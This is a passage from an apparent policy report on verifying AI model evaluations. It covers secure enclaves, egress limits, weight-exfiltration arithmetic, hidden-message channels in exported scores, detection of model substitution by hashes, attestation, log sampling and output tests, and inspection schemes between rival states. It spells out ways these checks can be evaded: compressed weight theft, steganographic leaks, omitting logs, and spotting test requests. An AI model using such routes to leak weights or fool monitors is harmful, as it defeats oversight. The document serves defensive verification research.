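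The demonstration shows that these tools can run on a very large model inside an enclave, but it used GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, so it does not show that they would keep a secret model safe. Pour Demain also demonstrated its access controls, but McCann-Sayles and Verma report no attempt to get around them. The planned functions are recording activations, steering the model, computing input gradients, and tracking which of a model's specialised subnetworks handles each token. They do not include fine-tuning, which Apollo Research counts as part of the minimum access evaluators need.

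*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems.

### How long it would take to leak the weights

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the test environment. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

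Take a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

With an egress limit of 1 megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a day, sending out the whole model would take:

10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 1,000,000 days, or about 2,700 years

However, a thief doesn't need an exact copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how compressing the weights first makes theft more feasible. The last column of the table assumes that a thief can make the file 16 times smaller and still have a useful model.

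| Egress limit | Time to leak 1 terabyte | Time if the thief compresses it 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a day | 2,700 years | 171 years |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2.7 years | 63 days |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 15 hours |

A limit of one megabyte a day therefore gives strong protection against theft of the whole model, even with heavy compression, while a limit of 100 gigabytes a day gives almost none. The calculation assumes that the limit covers every route out of the environment and the equipment enforcing it sits outside the enclave, where the evaluator's code can't change it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already uses egress limits.

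### Secrets small enough to get out

A model's architecture takes up far less space than its weights. A description of the number of layers, their width and how they connect might fit in 2,000 bytes. Even if the channel spread its daily megabyte evenly, at about 11.6 bytes a second, the description could get out in under three minutes. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) makes the same point about secret messages in a model's replies, where a leak may be too slow for bulk theft but still let small secrets through.

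The measurements can expose the architecture even if the evaluator isn't looking for it. The length of an activation list reveals the layer's width, and the number of layers available for study reveals the model's depth. An interface could hide some of this by letting evaluators ask for "the layer halfway through" and by returning only probe scores to their code.

Gradients can reveal a model's weights. In the earlier example, the output was 3a + 5b and the gradient was (3, 5), the model's two weights. A language model's gradients mix the effects of many layers, so nobody can read the weights from them as directly. But an interface that withholds the weights still reveals information about them if it provides gradients.

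Outputs are also valuable to a rival, which can train its own model to imitate them, a practice called distillation. Hurel and colleagues note that in 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. At about four bytes per token, a megabyte of text contains roughly 250,000 tokens, so a month at the limit of one megabyte a day would yield 7.5 million. Compressing the text would let more through. Customers can buy far more text than that through the ordinary interface, so ordinary answers add little to the risk. Raw reasoning and answers from a version without safeguards are more sensitive, because developers usually don't sell them.

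### Rich signals or tight limits

The export limit that protects the weights also restricts what evaluators can study. Suppose one layer's activations for each token are 8,192 two-byte numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. A study of 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each would produce 8.2 gigabytes from that layer alone. Exporting that data at 1 megabyte a day would take more than 22 years.

If the evaluator runs the probe inside the enclave and exports only a two-byte score for each token, the same study exports 1 megabyte, which takes a day. Exporting one score per prompt would reduce that to 2 kilobytes. For most studies, the evaluator should run its analysis inside the enclave. It can write and debug its code on an open model first, but it has to train the probe inside the enclave because another model's activations are arranged differently.

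This works well when the evaluator knows what to look for. It is much less suitable for exploration, in which researchers examine odd cases and change their methods as they go, because averages and scores can hide those cases.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests an even tighter arrangement for protecting the most capable models. A weaker model would write the full text, and the more capable model would only answer its questions, within a small bit limit. An evaluator could similarly ask yes-or-no questions about a model's activations. A thousand answers would take only 125 bytes, but the evaluator would learn nothing about possibilities it hadn't thought to ask about.

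Evaluators could instead explore freely inside a secure building and take away only their written findings. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes isolated networks, called "Weight Enclaves", for training models, running them and studying their internals. Each network stays within a single building, runs only authorised software and has a limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. The standard is about securing weights, but outside evaluators could work under the same rules. They would still remember what they saw, so this arrangement suits auditors better than a rival's engineers.

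### Who reviews what leaves

A developer that checks every output before release can see what the evaluator was looking for and delay an unwelcome result. Letting the evaluator check its own outputs instead leaves the developer with no protection against a dishonest evaluator.

An automatic filter avoids both problems if the two sides approve its code beforehand. It can enforce the format of each result, keep a running total of the bytes released and reject anything that nobody requested. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends similar controls for ordinary traffic from a model.

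But a filter can't detect a message hidden in acceptable numbers. Suppose the evaluator may export 1,000 scores, each a whole number from 0 to 100. At about 6.7 bits per score, a file with the right format and size could hold more than 800 bytes of hidden data, enough for a compact description of the architecture. The parties therefore also have to check the code that produces the scores, as in a double-blind test.

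In the 2024 rehearsal that Beers and Toner describe, both sides approved every computation. This would be very slow for an exploratory study with hundreds of computations. The parties could instead appoint a neutral reviewer, who would examine the code and a sample of the outputs and tell the developer only how much data had left and in what format. The reviewer would learn a good deal about the test and something about the model, but wouldn't need a copy of the weights.

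### Developers' objections

Developers mainly fear losing trade secrets. Hurel and colleagues take this fear seriously, noting that even access that looks low-risk can help someone carry out a worse attack later. But they oppose blanket restrictions and want protections that match the risks of each kind of test. Apollo Research expects that isolated test environments can protect developers' secrets, but leaves the technical details to other researchers. The calculations above support that view for the weights, if the enclave is secure. They support it much less for the architecture, which the parties will have to protect largely through code review and contracts.

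Even facts about the test set-up can be sensitive. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers may want to hide the size of their weights. Eight H200 GPUs together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so anyone who learns that a model ran on them knows it has at most about 1.1 trillion parameters at one byte each. A developer can make this estimate less precise by paying for more GPUs than the model needs.

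The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in a report on third-party assessments that outside tests can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems better. It also accepts that outsiders bring independent methods. Apollo Research replies that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as internal ones unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. That seems a sensible default when a test is meant to check the developer's claims. If Anthropic's staff had to measure Mythos Preview's activations to judge whether it recognized tests, an outsider who sees only its answers can't confirm what they found.

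The library that Pour Demain used works with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, but companies such as Google rely partly on their own code. A developer with its own software would have to build equivalent tools, and the evaluator would need some evidence that they record the model's real activations. The parties could first test the tools on an open model by running it on both the developer's software and vLLM and comparing the recorded activations.

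## Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Even a sound test covers only the file the evaluator received. The developer may serve customers a different file, or keep a more capable one for its own staff. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple point out that current evaluations give little assurance that the evaluator had the right model, or that nobody changed it afterwards.

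Mismatches are common among companies that serve openly available models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not fit the published weights. The cause could be fraud, a compressed copy of the model, or a software fault. *DiFR* describes a bug at Anthropic that kept its models from choosing their most likely next token. The bug went unnoticed for weeks and caused some replies to English prompts to contain Thai or Chinese characters.

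### Tying a result to the weights

The developer can commit to its weights before the test by publishing a hash of them, and the evaluator can include that hash in its report. A later comparison with a hash of the weights in use is exact and takes very little computation.

A hash comparison also fails after any change to the file, however small, and doesn't show how large the change was. Altering one weight in a trillion, converting the file to another format, and training the model for another month all produce a mismatch.

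Compression routinely causes this problem. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression and get the same file, partly because the file format has no place to record the software environment. Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four of the collections, then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

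An evaluator that accepts any compressed file close enough to its own copy leaves room for tampering. Liu and Tsai found that their statistical comparison could miss random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, and that it missed a deliberate edit to a few well-chosen ones. It is safer to record the compression settings and require an exact match. If the weights are secret, an enclave can do the compression and attest both hashes, as in the Prepare step of Attestable Audits.

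### Identifying everything around the weights

A deployed system also has a system prompt, the instructions the developer places before each user's request. It may have filters that block some requests or replies, and tools such as a web browser. These can matter as much as the weights, as Project Naptime's supporting software did for GPT-4 Turbo.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) finds that developers still lack a way to pin all the components of an AI system into one reproducible whole. A simple version would hash each component and then hash the results together:

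h = H(h_weights ‖ h_prompt ‖ h_tools ‖ h_filters ‖ h_settings)

The developer publishes h and gives the evaluator the five hashes inside it. If the developer later rewrites the system prompt, only h_prompt and h change, so the evaluator can tell that the prompt changed without reading it. The developer should add a long secret random number to short components before hashing them, to prevent the kind of guessing that Hashmarks is vulnerable to.

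A hash can show whether the list of tools or what the model may do with them has changed, but not whether the tools still return the same results. Search results change every day, and another company may update a tool without telling the developer.

### When a change calls for a new test

The simplest rule is that any new hash cancels the old result. Developers change their systems too often for that to work well, and the rule would discourage them from repairing a weak filter. A better rule lists the kinds of change in advance and ties each one to the claims it could affect:

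| Change | What it could affect | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights on new hardware or software | Small numerical differences, or a new bug | Run a short fixed set of prompts on both versions |
| Compressed weights | Abilities and refusals | Repeat the failure-rate tests, and any ability test whose result was close to a limit |
| Further training | Any property of the model | Repeat the whole evaluation |
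| New system prompt or filter | Failure rates and resistance to attack | Repeat those tests; results obtained without safeguards still apply |
| New tool or wider permissions | What the model can accomplish | Repeat the ability tests in which the tool could help |

Brief further training can remove a model's safeguards, so a rule should not exempt an update because the training was short.

A rule based on the size of a change also needs a fixed starting point. If a new test is due only when an update moves a score by more than one point, ten updates of 0.9 points each could move it by nine points without triggering a test. The parties should therefore compare each update with the last version the evaluator tested. The evaluator should make the comparison itself, on questions the developer hasn't seen, because the developer would gain from reporting a small change.

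Urgent repairs need an exception, or the rule will keep a model with a known fault in use. The parties could let the developer deploy a repair at once if it publishes the new hashes and the evaluator tests the new version within, say, two weeks.

These rules work only if someone can check what the developer is running.

### Attesting every response

The Inference protocol in Attestable Audits provides signed replies, which let the user's software detect a switched model from a single reply. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use the protocol to prove in court that the audited model was driving the car. The same check would also detect a wrong version that a company had deployed by mistake.

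*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compares ways to detect switched models and rates enclaves as the most robust defence against substitution in software. Users, like the evaluator in a test, need published hashes and software that outsiders can inspect.

Checking the model in use this way costs more than a test, because the developer has to run its whole service in enclaves. A 5% slowdown hardly matters in a test that lasts a few hours, but a service that needs 1,000 GPUs would need about 53 more for as long as it runs. Attestation is also vulnerable to attacks on the hardware, including those such as DDRop that forge reports.

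A signed reply is not evidence of how the developer handles requests elsewhere, so the developer could offer an attested service to the public and an unattested one to favoured customers. An agreement should therefore count any unattested reply as a breach, and users' software should reject such replies automatically.

### Re-running a random sample of requests

The developer can instead keep a log of requests, replies and settings. The evaluator picks some entries at random and runs them again on the committed weights. If the replies don't match, the developer may have used another model.

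Honest runs of the same model can also give different results, because computers round their sums. For example, a machine that keeps only two digits can get two answers when it adds 10, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 10.4 to 10, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 10 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 10.8 rounds to 11. GPUs add numbers in an order that depends partly on how many requests they are processing together. In one experiment that *DiFR* cites, a model given the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different replies.

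*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that most of this variation disappears if the developer logs, for each run, the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the model was divided among GPUs, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. With these fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except when the software used certain additions whose order can vary between runs. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor, so a verifier wouldn't need the same GPUs. The program matched four types of GPU exactly, but only on parts of a small model, with 4 billion parameters.

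In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), repeated GPU runs of a fixed model on a fixed input matched the first run in 16 of 20 cases. An unrecorded condition or additions performed in a varying order might explain the other four. An evaluator should therefore test the method on the developer's software before treating a mismatch as proof of cheating.

*DiFR* avoids the need for an exact match. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software can choose one at random by adding a random number to each score and taking the highest total. If the random numbers come from an agreed seed, the verifier can repeat the choice. Suppose "cat" scores 2.0 and "dog" 1.5, and the seed adds 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest developer returns "dog". If the log records "cat" instead, there is a gap of 0.3 between its total and the highest one. A different model produces more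 and larger gaps than the few small ones caused by rounding.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens from honest runs matched. The method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If the developer also saved a condensed record of the model's activations, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit version. But that record shows only that the right model processed the text, so a different model could have written it. The largest model in these tests had about 30 billion parameters.

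The verifier needs the weights for all of this. For a secret model, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes re-running the work in a data centre that both sides trust, which would report only whether the developer's declaration was correct. Xia and colleagues mention another approach, in which several providers run the same request and a referee settles any disagreement. This works if at least one provider is honest, but every provider would have to hold the secret weights.

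Cryptographic proofs would let the weights stay with the developer, but they are slow to produce. *Seal, Then Sample* reports about 13.9 hours to run and prove a single request to a model with 70 billion parameters, and 46 seconds to verify the proof. Proving 300 requests would therefore take one machine about 174 days. The method divides the computation into 163 pieces, and the proof covers only five of them. A developer that switched the whole model would almost certainly fail the check, but if it had altered a single piece, a random choice of five would include that piece only about 3% of the time.

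### How many requests to check

Suppose the developer sends 1% of requests to a different model, and the evaluator checks 300 requests chosen at random. If each check is perfect, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives the chance of catching at least one switched request:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951, or about 95%

The sample size needed depends on the share of requests that are switched, not on how busy the service is, as long as the log is much longer than the sample. A service with a million requests a day and one with a billion both need 300 checks. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching a developer that switches one request in 1,000.

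Re-running 300 requests is cheap. At the average of 6,000 tokens per request that Cankaya uses, they total 1.8 million tokens, and *DiFR* puts the cost of running current models at a few dollars per million tokens. Building a place that both sides trust with the weights would cost far more.

The 95% depends on three assumptions:

- **The log is complete.** If the developer leaves the switched requests out, the chance of catching one is zero, however large the sample.
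- **The developer can't predict the sample.** It should publish a hash of the whole log before anyone draws the random numbers. Otherwise it could correct the chosen entries first.
- **Each check is perfect.** If a check notices only half of the switched requests, the chance falls to about 78%, and the evaluator needs 598 requests to get back to 95%.

A very weak check can still work with a larger sample. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for random audits of this kind, gives the example of a check that never raises a false alarm but detects only 1% of dishonest replies. If the developer cheats on a tenth of its requests, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it.

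Users can help check whether the log is complete. The developer could give users signed receipts for their requests, so that anyone whose request was missing from the log could prove it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more thorough check for a whole data centre. The verifier captures, hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out, and the developer must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

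Random sampling works poorly against a developer that switches the model for only one customer. If that customer sends one request in 100,000, a sample of 300 requests has only a 0.3% chance of including one of theirs. The evaluator can address this by drawing a separate sample for each important customer.

Logs also conflict with privacy. They contain users' prompts, possibly including another evaluator's secret questions. If the developer has deleted a request under a "zero data retention" promise, nobody can re-run it. The developer could keep the log encrypted until the evaluator has drawn its sample, then open only the chosen entries inside an enclave. Customers would have to accept a short delay before the developer deletes their requests.

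### Comparing outputs through the public interface

An outsider can also send ordinary requests to the public service and judge from the replies whether they came from the claimed model. This needs no logs or special hardware.

Checking is difficult because honest services run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calculates how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. It then adjusts for any shift that affects all the replies together, since a change of settings usually causes one. Finally, it counts the replies that still look very unusual and flags the service if there are more than an honest service would produce.

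The test was tried with 200 requests on two open models. When a different model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions. When a different model answered 5%, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 96%. The test wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. One audit cost less than $0.16 in charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

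Detection was weakest when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. When 10% of requests went to the substitute, the test detected one copy of that release 33% of the time on short replies and 69% on long ones. It almost never detected another copy on long replies, and doubling the number of requests made no difference. This is a serious limit for a regulator, whose main worry may be a slightly altered version of the tested model. A developer could train the model further on one dangerous subject and leave its ordinary replies almost unchanged.

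Changes to the setup around a model can also cause it to fail an audit. One service that added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of those with long ones, although nothing suggested that it had switched the model. After a failed audit, an evaluator should ask for the settings or re-run logged requests before accusing anyone.

The test also requires a copy of the claimed model to score the replies, so an outsider can't run the test alone if the model is secret. The parties could do the scoring in an enclave that holds the committed weights and releases only the count of unusual replies.

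A dishonest provider may also recognise the tester. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could spot specially constructed test requests and send only those to the right model. Testers can make this harder by using natural prompts and ordinary customer accounts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concluded in 2025 that no software-based method available to users was both widely applicable and reliable against a provider determined to cheat.

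| Check | What it needs | Detection | Main cost | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attesting every response | Enclaves for the whole service, and users whose software checks signatures | Any switched model, from one reply, if the hardware is secure | Slower GPUs for as long as the service runs | Handling some requests outside the enclaves |
| Re-running logged requests | A complete log, and a trusted place that holds the weights | 95% with 300 requests if the developer switches 1% and each check is perfect | Building the trusted place | Leaving requests out of the log |
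| Comparing outputs | Public access, and a copy of the claimed model for scoring | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases, with 200 requests and 10% switched | Under $0.16 and a few GPU minutes per audit | Switching to a close relative of the tested model |

A regulator could use output comparison as an easy, frequent first check, and re-run logged requests when the result looks odd. That wouldn't be enough for a model the developer uses only internally, because no outsider can query it or examine signed replies. The regulator would also have to require logs of staff requests and some way to confirm that the logs were complete.

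### An undeclared model on undeclared machines

All three checks begin with a service or machine that the developer has declared. Suppose the developer trains a second model and runs it in a data centre that nobody else knows about. The declared model's hash would still match, its logs would be complete, and its public replies would look right. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates verifying declared uses from ruling out undeclared ones, which involves looking for hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

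## Testing between rival states that share no trusted chip

Ruling out hidden data centres is mainly the job of intelligence services and of inspectors who track AI chips from factory to scrapyard. But even two rivals that have declared all their data centres can't easily test each other's models, because there is no chip they both trust.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, all American companies, design the chips behind the main commercial enclaves. A Chinese evaluator would have to trust that the US government had never asked one of them for a backdoor. An American evaluator would have the same concern about Huawei and the Chinese government. Whichever chip they chose, one of the two states would probably host the hardware, and its engineers could attack it with far better equipment than the cheap devices that broke Intel and AMD enclaves in 2025.

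Closer inspection can't settle whether a chip is trustworthy. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Researchers have also shown that a saboteur can alter a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. This leaves no extra circuit to find, even with an electron microscope. A more trustworthy chip would take years to design and install. Replacing four million NVIDIA H100s would cost $120 billion, by the figures that Baker and colleagues use.

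### Recording everything and checking a sample

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system in which neither state has to trust the other's chips. In arms control terms, the state under inspection is the host and the other is the inspector. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each government colludes with all its companies and has the most advanced hackers in the world.

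Both states do want to avoid getting caught, however. Cryptographers call such a cheat a covert adversary, and the threat of discovery deters it when:

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

If the host would gain 10 units from a violation and lose 200 if caught, any chance of detection above 5% is enough to deter it. Nobody can put reliable numbers on a lead in military AI, but this reasoning is why the inspector can rely on random checks instead of watching every computation.

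The system works as follows:

1. Devices called network taps sit on the cables that carry data in and out of a group of AI servers. They hash the traffic without interpreting it and send only the hashes to the inspector.
2. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the host a copy of everything the taps send. The host recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the taps are sending nothing else.
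3. The host keeps the original data and a list of what each run of hashes contains, such as the reply to a particular request.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The host has to enter the matching data into a secure evaluation environment, a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre.
5. Those computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the work and test whether it obeyed the agreement. They release only an agreed answer, which might be no more than a list of the hashes that broke a rule.

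A host that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check. A re-run that gives a different output is harder to interpret, because either a false declaration or a technical fault could cause it. Cankaya wants the two states to study typical faults before the system goes into use and to agree on how an investigation would distinguish faults from cheating.

Cankaya calculates what sampling could achieve if zero-knowledge proofs eventually replaced the sealed environment. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers about 17 billion requests a day, 100 of the GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests daily at zkLLM's speed. If every proof passed, the inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of all requests broke the rules, after checking only one in 1.6 million. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs to produce the same number of proofs.

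That bound still leaves room for up to 4.8 million forbidden requests a day, easily enough for a hacking campaign with an approved model.

### Small computers that check fast ones

The secure evaluation environment contains at least three small clusters of computers, including one that the host trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one that a third party trusts. The clusters come from different suppliers and run different software. They all receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves unless their outputs match, so a dishonest cluster can block a result but can't forge one alone. It can also signal one bit of information to the outside by causing a mismatch on purpose. The states therefore agree in advance how many mismatches they will tolerate before they investigate.

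A state that wants to trust its own cluster completely also faces the problem that a computer simple enough to check thoroughly is far too slow to run a large model. Cankaya splits each cluster into a fast "executor", which can be an ordinary AI server that nobody trusts, and a small "instructor", which its owner builds and checks with great care. The instructor gives the executor the model and the prompt but withholds the answer that the host recorded, so the executor has to do the computation to produce a match. The instructor then compares the two answers, which takes very little hardware.

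An academic prototype called TrustGuard suggests that the hardware both states must trust could be simple. It placed a small checking device between an untrusted processor and the outside world, and the device repeated the processor's arithmetic before letting any output through. The device's design took only 3,543 lines of hardware description code.

Each state relies only on instructor chips that it makes at home, which excludes states that can't make any. The two sides also have to secure everything that connects the machines:

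| Part of the system | What the two sides do |
|---|---|
| Fibre splitters and one-way links | Both inspect them, and can take random samples to a laboratory. A simple splitter is two strands of glass fused together, with no logic that could hide a program. |
| Doors, walls and cables | They continuously monitor who enters, which devices those people touch and how the taps are wired. |
| Radio, sound and power lines | The inspector installs sensors that can send only an alarm. Filters and jammers weaken any hidden signal. |
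| The link that carries results out | The host's relay receives each message and sends it again at a randomised time, which removes signals hidden in the light or the timing. The inspector's machine gets a copy back, to check that the relay changed nothing. |
| The other side's chips | Neither state tries to prove them honest. |

This arrangement replaces the very hard problem of proving that a chip has no hidden flaw with many smaller problems that guards and technicians can work on. Several of these are still unsolved. Cankaya asks readers how to install the rival machines securely, how to power them without creating a hidden channel, and where to put the inspector's end of the link. Nobody has yet built the tamper-resistant filter that would strip hidden messages from the network traffic.

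### Running a capability test in the sealed environment

Cankaya designed the environment to check records of past work. The draft mentions passing a standard set of evaluations as a possible condition for approving a model, but gives no procedure for running them. With some changes, the same machines could run these evaluations.

The host would first publish a hash of its weights and surrounding software, and the inspector would publish a hash of its questions and grading program. Later re-runs of the host's ordinary traffic would show whether the host is using the weights that were tested.

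In the published design, the host can watch the one-way link that carries the inspector's challenges into the environment. This is harmless when a challenge is only a hash, but the host could also read any test questions sent over the link. To keep the questions secret, the inspector's staff could carry them in and load them behind the barrier, while the host's monitor checks only that no light travels the wrong way.

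All three clusters then hold both secrets. The inspector's machine has the host's weights in its memory, and the host's machine has the inspector's questions. The seal around the environment protects both secrets, and it has to be tighter than the one around the host's ordinary servers, where Cankaya considers it realistic to hold hidden signals below kilobits per second. A benchmark of 1,000 questions at 200 bytes each is 1.6 million bits, which the host's machine could send into the surrounding building in about 27 minutes through a leak of 1,000 bits a second. The draft does require a stricter standard for the environment, though mainly to protect the host.

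The test would also lose one of the design's best safeguards, which is that the executor in a re-run can't cheat because it doesn't have the recorded answer. A new test question has no recorded answer, so a sabotaged executor could make the model look weak without contradicting anything. Comparing the three clusters would expose this if their executors came from different makers, but not if all three used the same sabotaged chip. However, different chips round numbers differently, and the outputs have to match exactly. Each instructor could instead recompute a random sample of answers slowly, using a program like Cankaya's that imitates the original chip's rounding. This would have to wait until such a program can handle large models. If an executor had tampered with 5% of the answers, checking 60 answers would catch it 95% of the time.

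The testing does not require much hardware. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, the three clusters would need at least 24 H200 GPUs in total.

Once the answers match, the clusters grade them and release a single bit, pass or fail. Baker and colleagues note that the inspector can extract few secrets through such a small result, even when the host can't read the test. They add that the approved program can let the inspector's test run the model but not read individual weights. As in the millionaires' problem, the states should also fix the pass mark and the number of runs, or repeated tests could reveal the exact score.

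Even a one-bit result can reveal an important secret. If the host trained the model on its military files, the inspector could fill its "biology test" with questions about a secret submarine programme and use the pass or fail result to check whether its intelligence was right. The host couldn't object because it never sees the questions. A third party that both states accept could read the questions and confirm that they are about biology, but it would then know the inspector's secrets.

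The host also needs protection against a grading program that fails every model. The environment could run the same test on two openly available models, one known to have the ability and one known to lack it, and mix their answers with the host's. If the grader failed both, that would show its results were unreliable. This defence is incomplete because a carefully written grader might identify the host's model by its style.

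After the test, the states have to make sure that no machine keeps a copy of the weights. They can fill a machine's memory with random data and then check that it can return randomly chosen pieces, which shows that no space remains for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. Physically destroying machines that have held a rival's weights seems safer.

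This test, like any sealed test, would leave little room for elicitation. Harack and colleagues consider letting human assessors into a secure site, where they could examine parts of the data and send out one bit for each judgement, perhaps with a flag that both sides can see from outside. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban of some years on working for any government or leading AI company. For the most sensitive cases, Harack and colleagues also consider having the assessors live in isolation for years, but they think this would be unworkable in most situations.

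### Where the Oxford plan puts its trust

Harack and colleagues aim for "verifiable confidential computing", in which the host keeps its computations secret but can later prove exactly what it did. In both approaches they describe, the host's data centre produces commitments as it works. The host later takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both states have built, inspected and guarded. The data must match the commitments, and the neutral centre runs the inspector's secret tests on the data.

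The first approach gets its commitments from the enclaves already built into leading AI chips. The second gets them from networking equipment that commits to all the traffic, much like Cankaya's taps, and it works even if the AI chips have no security features. A host could run both at once, so that cheating would require defeating two unrelated systems.

The neutral data centre in both approaches relies on confidential computing to keep the model and the tests apart, so the second approach doesn't avoid the need for a trusted chip. Guards can stop people from attacking the chips but can't remove a flaw the designer put there. The report uses "confidential computing" for a wide family of methods, so a different kind of hardware could replace the enclave, but it doesn't specify which hardware two rivals would both accept. Cankaya's three competing clusters are one possible answer.

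For a capability test, a neutral site has an advantage over an environment in the host's own building because the test questions are less likely to leak to the host. But the host's weights then have to leave its premises, even if only in encrypted form. Cankaya rejects this and keeps confidential data in the host's facility. The better site depends on whether the states most need to protect the questions or the weights.

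Harack and colleagues also suggest a way to stop a host from using a model before testing is finished. Equipment in the data centre would encrypt the finished weights with two keys, one from each state. The host would get the inspector's key only after the neutral centre had completed its tests. The inspector would never see the weights, but it could delay the use of an expensive model, which a host in a race might fear.

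### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues start from the assumption that any single method may fail. They propose six "layers", each of which could in principle check compliance from start to finish:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Use in a capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Untrusted suppliers, and a poor security record | Could run the test in an enclave |
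| Network taps | Devices compare the traffic between chips with the host's declaration | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Help show which model ran |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work explains the chips' total use | Unsolved technical problems | Help reveal an undeclared model on declared chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty | Could expose a substituted model |
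| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well | Could expose a substituted model |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on the host | Hard for others to confirm | Could find a model that the host never declared |

The report proposes testing a model off the chip, in a "trusted cluster" whose security is split between the two sides. The inspector supplies, guards and operates the computers, while the host controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. This protects the host's weights without requiring the host to trust the inspector's chips. But the host has no computer of its own in the test, so it can't tell whether a "fail" verdict is genuine. Cankaya handles this better by requiring three clusters to agree.

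As with chips from several makers, shared weaknesses reduce the benefit of several layers. The tap and sensor layers would probably both send their data to trusted clusters for analysis, so one flaw in a cluster could defeat both. Whistleblowers and spies depend less on the hardware, but they are unlikely to know whether a model can design a weapon.

### How ready the three plans are

Baker and colleagues limit their plan to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and they accept that smaller uses of a powerful model might also be dangerous. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that states will be able to train large models across many small data centres, so their inspectors would have to cover far more sites.

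Opinions differ most clearly on existing enclaves. Harack and colleagues think the security features in current chips could allow a quick start, but warn that a capable state might break them. Baker and colleagues expect current and next-generation features to fall short. They cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to building advanced chips that two rivals could both trust.

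| Plan | Where a sensitive test would run | What the states must trust | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Inside the host's data centre | Each side's own small computers, simple optical parts and physical guards | A working draft; aims for installation in weeks or months, with key parts unbuilt |
| Harack and colleagues | A neutral data centre | Confidential computing, joint inspection and guards | Not possible today for rules on data-centre computing; possible with five years of serious effort |
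| Baker and colleagues | A trusted cluster, on or off the host's site | The inspector's computers and the host's guards, backed by other layers | No date; states could probably evade the technical layers until research advances |

According to the Oxford estimate, which is the most specific, simple devices outside the chip might take only months to design and install. None of these figures comes from a trial between states. Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports and Baker commented on Cankaya's draft, so the agreement among the three groups is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. All three estimates also depend on creating a sealed place where neither government can steal from the other, which is unproven.

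### What nuclear inspectors managed

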